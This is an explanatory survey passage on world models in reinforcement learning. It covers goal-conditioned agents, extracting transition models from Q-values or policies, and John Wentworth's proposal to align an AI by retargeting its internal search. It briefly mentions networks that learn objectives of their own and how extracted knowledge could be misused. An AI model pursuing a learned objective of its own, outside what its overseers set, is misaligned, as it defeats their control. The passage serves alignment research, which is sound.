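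Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, turned this argument into an algorithm. It looks for the simplest model that keeps the loss of value below a chosen limit, or the best model that fits a given capacity. They illustrate the problem with an environment made of many independent parts, in which the first part gives a reward of up to 1 per step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3 and so on. With 1,000 parts, the first 100 account for about 69% of the maximum reward. An agent that learns all 1,000 devotes most of its effort to the 900 parts that supply the other 31%.

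The argument works as long as the reward stays the same. If a new reward depends on part 900, an agent that modelled only the first 100 parts can't plan for it. An agent with limited capacity has to leave something out, but it doesn't follow that a single reward should determine what it models.

One alternative is to train the model on prediction as well as reward. Anand and colleagues found that this can help even with the original kind of reward. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.64 when the model also had to predict its own future hidden states. They suggest that in complex environments, rewards alone may be too weak a signal to teach the model even the parts of the world that matter for the task. In Meta-World, however, the extra prediction gave no clear benefit on new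 tasks, perhaps because the agents had collected their data while pursuing the old ones.

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, also changed the data the model learned from. They first rewarded a self-predicting version of MuZero only for reaching unfamiliar observations, so no single task shaped its model. The agent still had to relearn for particular tasks, but after this further training it did better than agents without a model. Both the dynamics network and the policy from the exploration phase contributed. The advantage was greater when the agent had explored the same environment in which it later worked.

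Researchers still disagree about how much a model should leave out. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) argues for keeping exactly the information the current task needs, and has the agent run new experiments when the task changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends reusable knowledge of objects and physics instead of a separate model for every task. *VPFlow* (2026) is among the designs in between. It keeps value equivalence but makes the goal an input to the value function, so the model has to preserve differences that matter for any training goal.

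*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) divides the latent state into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, a set of symbols with fixed meanings, while the second helps reconstruct what the agent observes. The agent can then switch to any new reward defined over those symbols without further experience. As with FIRM-WM's labelled coordinates, someone has to decide in advance what the symbols cover.

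## A robot arm trained on positions and retargeted to speeds

A MuZero agent learns its world model for one reward, so the model can leave out anything that reward doesn't depend on. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single agent trains on many goals. Most of these agents are model-free, but the values they learn for every goal depend on the same transitions, so with enough goals, researchers can infer the transitions from the values. In 2026, researchers did this with a simulated robot arm that had trained only to reach positions. They then used the recovered world model to compute a policy that brought the arm to a chosen speed.

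### The goal as an input

The corridor agent's stored Q-values didn't indicate which goal they were for. A goal-conditioned agent learns Q(s, a, g), a Q-value for each combination of state, action and goal. When its goal input changes from cell 5 to cell 1, it uses different Q-values and turns left.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. Horde, a system from 2011, used shared experience to update a separate value function for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these separate functions with one neural network and showed that it could estimate values for goals that were not in its training data.

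Learning is slow if the agent earns a reward only at the goal, because at first it hardly ever gets there. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare the problem to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their program learns from failures in the same way:

1. The agent attempts a goal, and the program stores each move with its reward.
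2. The program picks a state that the agent did reach, such as the last one.
3. It stores the same moves again as if that state had been the goal, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The agent trains on both versions.

If the corridor agent starts at cell 3 and aims for cell 5 but ends up at cell 1, relabelling the attempt with cell 1 as its goal makes it a successful example of reaching cell 1. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do.

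Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a random pattern. A standard deep Q-learning agent could solve the task with up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it could handle 50 bits, which allow more than a quadrillion patterns. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, and the policies then worked on a physical robot.

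The method still depends on where the agent goes. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance, so an agent may have only failures to learn from. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) use a network that outputs values for every goal at once, so each move updates all of them. This ran more than 250 times faster than relabelling each move for every goal.

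### Where goal-conditioned agents fail

An agent that accepts a goal as input may still fail to reach it. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 85 datasets that researchers still use, tested six methods that learn from recordings. In the largest maze, the best method guided a four-legged robot to 65% of its goals when the recordings contained long journeys. When each recording covered at most four maze cells, so that the agent had to join several together, the best result was 2%. When a robot arm had to rearrange cubes, the best success rate fell from 68% with one cube to 40% with two, 4% with three and zero with four, although the recordings showed the arm moving cubes one after another.

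New surroundings cause a different kind of failure. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) added random maze layouts to the benchmark and combined each method with planning at test time. In unfamiliar medium-sized mazes, after training on long journeys, two methods guided a point mass to about 90% of its goals. Three others, including HILP and HIQL, reached none, although HIQL had reached 79% of the goals in the benchmark's original medium maze without this planning step. As in PLDM's maze tests, a good score in a familiar maze did not reliably predict performance in new ones.

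*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) handles goals outside the range of the demonstrations by learning how actions should change as the goal changes. It substantially raised success on such goals in five simulated and two real manipulation tasks. However, the method needs goals written as compact lists of numbers and has not yet been extended to pictures or sentences.

None of this changes the format of the goal. A network whose goal input is a position has no place for a speed.

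### A frozen policy and an inferred goal

*Freeze the Policy, Infer the Goal* presents a 2026 method that takes its new goal from a demonstration, which is sometimes easier to give than a description. The demonstrator can have a differently shaped body or be filmed from another angle. The method first trains a goal-conditioned policy on unlabelled recordings of the agent's own body, using a world model and rewards based on distance. The policy then stays fixed. Given a demonstration, the program searches for the goal vector that the world model predicts will make the agent's behaviour best match the demonstrator's. It measures the match by optimal transport, which calculates how far one set of states would have to move to coincide with another.

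This is retargeting in the strict sense, because the trained policy itself pursues the new goal and the program recomputes only its input. The method outperformed its competitors on simulated control tasks with changed bodies and viewpoints. It can also fine-tune the agent lightly, but with the policy frozen it can produce only behaviours that some goal vector brings out.

*Demo-JEPA* (2026) also starts from a demonstration but turns it into a series of latent goals. A planner works on each goal until the robot comes close enough to it, then moves to the next. The demonstration thus specifies an order of events, which a single goal vector doesn't necessarily do.

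### One equation for each goal

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues take a different approach in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They leave the goal input alone and extract a world model from the Q-values. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, with the goal added as an input:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′, g)

W(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. Under goal g, W is the reward on arriving at s′ plus the discounted value V of continuing from there. If the run ends on arrival, W is just the reward.

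In ordinary Q-learning, the world supplies the transitions and the agent learns the values. Here the agent has already learned the values, and its trainers know the rewards, so P is the only unknown. For a given state and action, each goal supplies one linear equation in the probabilities of the next states. Stacking the equations for all goals gives a linear system:

W P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

W now has one row per goal and one column per state.

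Suppose someone has the corridor agent's Q-values and wants to find out where moving right from cell 1 leads. The worth of arriving in each cell is:

| Next cell | Worth if the goal is cell 3 | Worth if the goal is cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the agent trained only on reaching cell 3, its Q-value for moving right from cell 1 is 0.9. That value is consistent with landing in cell 2, where the agent actually lands, or in cell 4, because both are one step from cell 3. Training on reaching cell 5 as well adds a second Q-value for the same move, 0.729. This second value would be 0.9 if the move led to cell 4, so the move must lead to cell 2.

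The two goals identify the transition only if each action has a single certain result. If moves can be random, the agent might land in cell 3 about 47% of the time and otherwise stay in cell 1, which would again give an average worth of 0.9 for the first goal and 0.729 for the second. Putting a goal in each of the five cells adds enough equations to rule out every such mixture, so that only the true transition satisfies them all.

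Letcher and colleagues call their procedure P-learning. It starts with a guess at P and repeatedly reduces the mismatch between the two sides:

P ← P − α Wᵀ(W P − Q)

The bracket contains one error per goal, Wᵀ converts these errors into corrections to the probabilities, and α sets the step size. If the equations have a unique solution, every starting guess leads to it. Otherwise, the procedure ends at the solution closest to the starting guess, so part of the answer comes from that guess. In continuous worlds, a neural network predicts the next state and is trained to reduce the same errors. P-learning requires only the ability to query the agent's Q-values, with no experience from the environment.

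### How many goals are enough

The number of goals required depends mainly on whether actions have certain results and whether the states form a finite list. Letcher and colleagues proved that these conditions are sufficient when the Q-values are exact:

| States and rewards | Certain results | Random results |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of states | One goal, for almost every reward function | As many goals as states, for almost every set of reward functions |
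| Continuous states, reward fades smoothly with distance | A large enough finite number of goals | Goals that fill some region, however small |
| Continuous states, reward only within a fixed distance | Goals that cover all the states and a margin around them | The same |

The first row includes "almost" because of exceptions such as the tie created by a reward in cell 3 alone. Adding a small random number to every state's reward breaks such ties. In continuous worlds with random results, the proofs cover only agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal. Extending them to goal-conditioned policies remains an open problem.

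In many worlds, an action's result is uncertain but limited to nearby states. If each action has at most N possible results, N − 1 goals are enough when those results are known in advance, and 2N − 1 when they are not. This again holds for almost all reward functions. The number of goals needed then depends on how many states a single action can lead to, rather than on the size of the world.

More information about a single goal can't always replace a second goal. For example, the button might open the green room every time, or it might open the red or blue room with equal probability. The agent then stays in whichever room it enters and earns 0 per step in red, 5 in green and 10 in blue. Both worlds give the same average reward whatever the discount factor, and the policy makes no difference because the agent has no choices left. Letcher and colleagues proved that such cases exist in worlds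 with four or more states. A goal that rewards only the green room would distinguish the two worlds.

Real agents' Q-values are approximate. In a finite, deterministic world, P-learning still recovers every transition if the errors are small compared with the differences between columns of W. When transitions are random, the bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the error in the Q-values. With enough goals, even badly wrong Q-values nearly always have a single best-fitting model, but that model may not match the actual environment.

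### Four rooms, wind and teleporters

The first tests used FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells forming four rooms connected by gaps in the walls. Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a version of Q-learning and hindsight relabelling. They then extracted a world model, computed policies inside it, and tested those policies in the real grid. The new tasks asked the agent to reach a target while avoiding "unsafe" cells that ended the run with no reward.

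When moves were deterministic, one training goal was enough to extract a model with no errors, and the model's policies were optimal on both new tasks. For this test, the experimenters added random numbers to the reward of each cell, as recommended with the theorem.

In the windy version, a move went in the intended direction half the time and veered 90 degrees to each side a quarter of the time. Four training goals brought the new policies within about 1% of the best possible return. The extraction relied on prior knowledge that a move can end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. That left five unknown probabilities for each action instead of 68, so the four goals fit the theorem's N − 1.

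In the third version, four cells teleported the agent to a random one of 16 cells in the opposite room. The theory guarantees success with 68 goals, one for each cell, but 20 goals were enough to bring the policies within about 0.1% of the optimum. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a particular world may need far fewer goals.

### From positions to speeds

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, each with an angle and a speed. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to control it using just four goals, which were the fingertip positions one unit to the right of, to the left of, above and below the base. The agent earned a reward and the episode ended when the fingertip came within 0.2 units of the goal. Because the arm's states are continuous, the theory for this kind of reward would require infinitely many goals, covering angles and speeds as well as positions.

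The extracted model was accurate even though the Q-values were not, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57 for the Q-values. This is possible partly because, away from the goal, the reward is zero and the Bellman equation only relates values to one another. If every value were 20% too low, both sides of the equation would shrink by the same factor and the same transitions would still fit.

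A model trained on position goals can also learn about speed, because an arm's speed affects how soon it reaches a position. An arm swinging towards the target has a higher value than one at the same angle swinging away. To match these values, the model has to predict the next speed as well as the next angle.

The researchers then chose three goals unlike those in training:

- *Far fingertip*: reach a point two units from the base, twice as far as any training goal and at the limit of the arm's reach.
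- *Target angle*: fold the arm back on itself in one particular direction. Every folded pose puts the fingertip at the base, so a fingertip position can't single this one out.
- *Target velocity*: bring both joints to a speed of 2.

For each goal, the researchers used only the extracted model to compute a policy by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. They then ran the policy on the simulated arm itself. On all three goals, the policy's average return was close to that of an optimal policy.

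The speed result is the most surprising because no training reward depended on speed. The model also had to extrapolate to reach a speed of 2, since P-learning had fitted it on states with joint speeds between −1 and 1. Successor features built from the training positions couldn't have produced this policy, because no weighted sum of position rewards gives a reward for speed.

### Training on speeds instead

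In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough momentum to climb out. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and extracted its world model. Policies computed in that model did well at reaching a given speed, climbing the hill without exceeding a speed limit, and going to the nearer of two targets. The speed limit ruled out the usual solution, which needs a faster run-up.

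A second agent, trained on four target speeds, learned a model about 42 times closer to the first agent's model than either model was to the real dynamics. The two agents therefore learned nearly the same model of the world, including the same mistakes. Their goals were quite different, so the mistakes probably came from something the agents shared, such as the network design or the extraction procedure.

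The researchers informally hypothesize that an agent trained on a few goals about some variables tends to learn the dynamics of every variable those goals depend on. This would also limit retargeting. If the arm carried a lamp that never affected its movement, learning its Q-values would not require predicting the lamp, so the arm could not be retargeted to switch it on.

### Better agents had better models

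Letcher and colleagues tested whether stronger agents contain better models by training Reacher agents with 42 network designs, ten times each. The designs ranged from one to six layers deep and from 32 to 2,048 units wide. Ranking them by average return on the four training goals gave almost the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of the extracted model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Return on the training goals had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the extracted policies' return on the three new goals. Accuracy and performance also rose together during training.

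The agents in this comparison had the same arm and four goals, and differed only in network size. A larger network may improve both measures without either causing the other. The correlation also can't show that a strong agent trained on a single goal would contain a good model. In a random world, such an agent's Q-values could be perfect and still be consistent with several models.

### A second policy, with the first agent unchanged

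The Reacher agent never pursued a speed goal. Its Q-network still accepts only the positions it trained on, and the agent would reach for them as before if it were run again. Value iteration computed the speed policy from scratch, using a simulator derived from the agent's own Q-values, so this is relearning on simulated experience. When researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice, by contrast, the same animals acted on what they already knew.

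For an operator who has specified the wrong goal, the distinction may matter less than the method's speed. Training the agent took under five minutes on one GPU, and extracting the model took under ten seconds. The operator could then write any reward over angles and speeds and compute a policy for it without collecting new data. Letcher and colleagues mention using the method this way for agents with misspecified rewards, and also suggest auditing an agent by inspecting its model. But someone with access to an agent's Q-values could also use its knowledge for other goals, even if it was trained only on approved ones.

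Value iteration on a grid would not scale to a large body. The researchers divided each of the arm's two angles and two speeds into 50 values, which gives about six million grid points. Each further joint would multiply that by 2,500. Other learning algorithms could use the extracted model without a grid, but they would still need an accurate model extracted from a much larger agent's values. The researchers have not tested P-learning on very large finite worlds or where the agent sees only part of the state. P-learning also requires Q-values, which many agents never learn. For agents without Q-values, Richens and colleagues proved a related result that uses only the agent's policy.

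## A theorem that agents competent at many goals encode a world model

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that if an agent does well at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its actions can work out how its world behaves. Recovering this world model requires only the agent's policy, not the Q-values that P-learning needs. The result is relevant to an old dispute in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

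### Goals built from steps and alternatives

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the list. In the corridor, reaching cell 5 and then cell 1 is a sequential goal of depth 2. An *either-or goal* is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds by completing any of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

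The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best policy repairs the machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must manage at least 60%. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal of depth n or less. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate worked out from the agent's policy. Then

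|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.05 at a depth of 201. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs a depth of 501 to reach the 0.1 bound. So even an agent that does badly at very long goals must have learned accurate information, as long as its performance stays above some fixed fraction of the best possible.

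### Reading a probability from the first move

Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, so that moving right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 3. The agent starts in cell 1. An outsider can recover the 0.7 as follows:

1. The outsider offers an either-or goal. In the first alternative, the agent starts by moving left, then tries moving right from cell 3 ten times and reaches cell 4 *at most* k times. In the second, it starts by moving right, then makes the same ten attempts and reaches cell 4 *more than* k times.
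2. The agent's first move commits it to one alternative. The outsider records the move and ignores the rest.
3. The outsider repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the agent switches to "at most k".
4. Dividing that k by ten gives the estimate.

The chance of at most six successes in ten is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Longer goals narrow this range because the share of successes varies less over many attempts.

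The walk back to cell 3 between attempts doesn't affect the odds, because the goal has no deadline and the agent can always return eventually. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state fills in the whole transition table. The procedure works on any agent that meets the assumptions and needs access only to the agent's choices, unlike probing a network's internals.

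These goals are close to direct questions about probabilities. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent could move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible. Only the first action requires knowledge, so the proof relies more on the agent's judgement of probabilities than on its ability to find its way. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as "reach cell 4 on three attempts in a row, or miss it on five attempts in a row". With these goals, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

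### Agents that look one step ahead

The second theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Such an agent can act perfectly and still reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. For example, if the goal is to be in cell 4 at the next step, moving right from cell 3 is the best choice whether it works 70% or 60% of the time. The proof uses the extreme case of a world where every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are.

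This result exposes a weakness in Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that controlling a system requires a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the 1970 theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a deterministic policy. By that standard, a controller that took the same action in every state would count as a model.

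### Tests on agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and used a simpler version of the procedure much like the one Cifuentes later analysed. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates were nevertheless good for well-trained agents:

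| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely reduced the error, probably because the remaining error came from the agent itself. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is competent according to its own world model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

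The experiment is weak evidence that agents trained without a model contain a hidden one. The test agents were model-based. Each estimated a transition table from its training steps and used that table to choose its actions, so the procedure recovered a model that the experimenters had built into the agents.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps to explain why the method tolerated so many failures. Nayebi proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low *average* failure rate over the questions asked and also covers agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes's version for such agents keeps the worst-case standard and requires δ to be below 0.5. Above that, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin at every question, and its choices would reveal nothing.

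### Competence in pieces

A stronger objection is to the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions based only on the current state and goal will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small losses compound, so an agent that loses 1% of its remaining chance of success at each step has less than 1% of the best possible chance left after 500 steps.

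They therefore certify transitions one at a time. They use a program to test the agent with a series of either-or questions about a single transition and check whether the point where its answers switch is consistent with the true probability. For transitions that pass, they proved a tighter bound. With goals of depth 100 in their test world, it limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem. But the check requires the true probability, from a simulator or measurement, so it can audit an agent's knowledge but can't be used to learn how an unknown world works. It also passes only transitions where the agent's answers fit the true probability, so low errors among them are unsurprising.

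A test in a maze with 625 states is more informative about new goals. The agents planned with an incomplete model built from random walks. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents took nearly optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agents often got stuck in loops. The planner was the same in both cases, so success depended on whether the agent had learned the part of the maze containing the goal.

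Lu and colleagues also proved that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would be competent, so an observer can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise proves only that agents competent at a fixed range of tasks have a partial world model.

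The procedure can miss rare events even when the agent is perfect. Suppose a move causes a fall 1% of the time. The chance of no falls in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so a perfect agent always bets on "at most k" falls, even for k = 0, and the procedure estimates the probability of a fall as zero. An agent can therefore do as well as possible on these goals without encoding that the move can cause a fall, which matters if its next goal is to avoid falling.

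### Hidden states and untested distinctions

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. Cifuentes showed that the theorem still holds if the goals refer to true states, because even an agent that sees nothing must know the odds to choose well between "at most k" and "more than k". If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the theorem can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transitions, so they can't be recovered from it.

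Nayebi also found that when an agent with a partial view bets on whether an event will happen, its choice shows only whether the event is more likely than not. It would bet the same way at 60% as at 90%. To recover the number, the questioner has to offer a choice between the event and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds. Nayebi proved that an agent with a low failure rate must remember differences between past events if they call for opposite, confident predictions, but need not remember anything its tasks never test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to agents that are not told which task or environment they face. Any world model must then be in the agent's memory of its own experience, because nobody can extract it by changing the input.

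Some goals, such as "cause no harm that would not have happened anyway", depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and even a perfect transition table doesn't determine that. Nayebi proves this using an example of the following form. A lamp comes on half the time whether or not someone presses a button. In one world, whether it comes on depends only on a hidden coin flip. In the other, pressing the button reverses the outcome the coin would have produced. Both worlds have the same transition probabilities. But if nobody presses the button and the lamp comes on, it would also have come on after a press in the first world, but not in the second.

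### Robustness to a changed world

In an earlier result, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt kept the goal fixed and changed the world. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures only patients of one hidden type and treatment B cures only the others. The experimenter sets the share of A's type, tells the agent, and watches for the share at which it switches from B to A. If a perfect agent switches at 60%, the treatments must be equally good there:

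0.6 × A's cure rate = 0.4 × B's cure rate

B therefore cures its type of patient 1.5 times as often as A cures its own. Richens and Everitt combined many such changes to prove that the behavior of an agent that stays close to optimal under all of them determines an approximate causal model of its world. In almost all cases, the behavior of a perfectly adaptable agent determines the model exactly. Their setting excludes decisions that alter the variables the agent's score depends on. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequential decisions.

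This causal model covers only variables that affect the agent's score, so it is not goal-independent. For example, a medical agent could adapt to any change in its patients without learning anything about the hospital's heating.

Competence at many goals leaves a different gap, in knowledge of cause and effect. If a lamp and its sensor always change at the same step, a transition table can record that they change together without recording that the lamp controls the sensor. An agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which one controls the other, but it needs to know once someone covers the sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new worlds requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

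### Encoded information and a usable model

None of these theorems shows that an agent has a separate part that predicts the next state. An agent could be one enormous table that lists an action for every goal and every history. If the actions are good enough, the theorem applies and an outsider can recover the transition probabilities, even though no entry in the table is a probability and the agent never predicts or plans anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem. Nayebi does derive a kind of modularity for agents whose tasks fall into separate groups, but it requires only that the agent's memory preserve the distinctions each group needs, which a single network without separate parts could do.

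*General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues, concludes that there is "no model-free path to AGI". This is true in the sense that a general agent must acquire the information in a world model, however it is trained. It doesn't rule out reaching general competence by model-free training, because an agent trained that way could acquire the information without storing it as a model.

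The theorem assumes much of what an operator would want to know about retargeting an agent. An agent that is competent at every goal of depth n already accepts any of them as input and needs no further training. Retargeting is harder for goals outside that set. The theorem's goals specify what to reach and in what order, but they can't express the goal that the corridor agent stay out of cell 2 forever. The agent has no input for such a goal, much as the goal-conditioned policies in the chase test had no input for avoiding a state.

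The extracted table would still be useful. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check the plans of agents that know more than their supervisors. A planner could also use the table to compute a policy for staying out of cell 2. As with the robot arm, though, this policy would replace the agent's own. Redirecting the original agent would require it to have a part that accepts the new goal and applies what the agent knows, and a competent policy doesn't guarantee that such a part exists.

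## A proposal to redirect the search inside a trained AI

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed aligning a trained AI by finding the planner inside it and giving that planner a different goal, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* supposes that capable AI systems will develop an internal planner that accepts many goals. The post reports no experiments, though researchers have since tried to change the goals of small trained networks.

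### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal assumes access to very good interpretability tools, which translate the activity inside a neural network into terms people understand. It also makes two assumptions about the AI.

One is that the AI has an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (accepting correction). The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds trained in the same environment end up with much the same concepts. If some version of it is true, the AI is likely to have such a concept.

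The other assumption is that training has produced a *general-purpose search*, a planning process that can take many different goals as input and look for ways to reach each one. Wentworth takes this from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on networks that learn to pursue objectives of their own.

Given both, the engineers proceed in three steps:

1. They identify the AI's internal concept for the target they have chosen.
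2. They identify the search process.
3. They rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing a description in the AI's internal language than looking up a concept. Some targets will be easier to describe than others, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is easier than "human values".

Alignment researchers often split their problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI system, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue it. Ordinary training rewards good behaviour but doesn't determine which goal the network acquires. Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem completely because it writes the goal in directly. The outer problem remains, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong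 goal could be fatal.

The claim about inner alignment holds only if the search controls everything the system does. Meta Motivo's training on human movement shaped all its policies, whatever reward the user specified. An AI with similar tendencies outside its search would keep them after the edit.

Wentworth also argues that relying on these assumptions carries little risk, because if AI concepts don't match human ones, most other plans that use interpretability fail too, and an AI without general-purpose search may not be dangerous. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that some other plans can use much weaker interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other is thinking about pathogens. Such a partial reading of an AI's thoughts doesn't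 help with retargeting.

### Why a trained system might contain a search

Wentworth explained what he meant by "search" later the same month in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Many readers had wrongly taken it to mean generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is close to what PLDM's sampling planner does.

For example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first picks a free slot in the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint. The choice of store can wait, since there are a dozen of them. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the slot should be late in the day. The person has now ruled out nearly every possible plan without looking at a complete one. Wentworth accepts that people sometimes guess and check, but guessing only works once they have reduced the problem to a few dimensions.

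A planner of this kind also calls itself to solve subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may first use the same procedure to find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The procedure therefore needs to take the goal as an input, which is Wentworth's main reason for expecting a search that engineers can retarget rather than one with a single goal built in.

The argument that training would find such a procedure is based on the procedure's compactness. If a solution needs few of a network's parameters, the rest can vary without doing harm, so a larger share of all possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find it. A procedure for working out answers is shorter than a list of answers if the problems are varied enough. One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorised a response.

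Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, disputed the compactness argument. Standard training favours small weights, which is not obviously the same as favouring short programs. Vendrov also noted that researchers could shrink language models only about twofold before performance collapsed, so most of the parameters seemed to be doing something. A network also needs some kind of loop to call its own search repeatedly, and the transformers behind today's language models have no such loop within a single pass. Still, Wentworth's comments on heuristics made Vendrov much more inclined to expect learned search.

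### Shortcuts that depend on the goal

Shah's objection centred on heuristics, the shortcuts that make a search feasible. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the selection happens when those plans are proposed. If training shaped the proposals for the old goal, changing how the model ranks them may achieve little. The robot arms in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests had this problem when their world model could choose only among a trained policy's proposals.

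The two argued it out using A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A\* always extends the route with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach place n and h(n) is a heuristic, an estimate of the distance still to go. Shah's worry was that h is specific to the goal, and that a powerful AI would need heuristics far more specialised than today's.

Wentworth answered that a general method called relaxation can generate heuristics. The method is to drop some constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, which the program can recompute at once for any new exit.

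The guide can be poor. In the earlier example, where a wall separates the agent from its goal, relaxation gives h = 4, although the route through the door is about 40 pixels long. A\* would eventually get through the door because it keeps track of alternatives, but it would examine many useless positions first.

Wentworth's second answer was that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time should 
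choose a time first, whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a film. Goals pursued in the same world share its constraints, such as physical laws, money and hours in the day, and a few of these usually matter most. But the examples mostly involve similar kinds of goals, and Wentworth granted that the straight-line distance heuristic is no use for moderating an online debate.

### The pawn-hoarding chess engine

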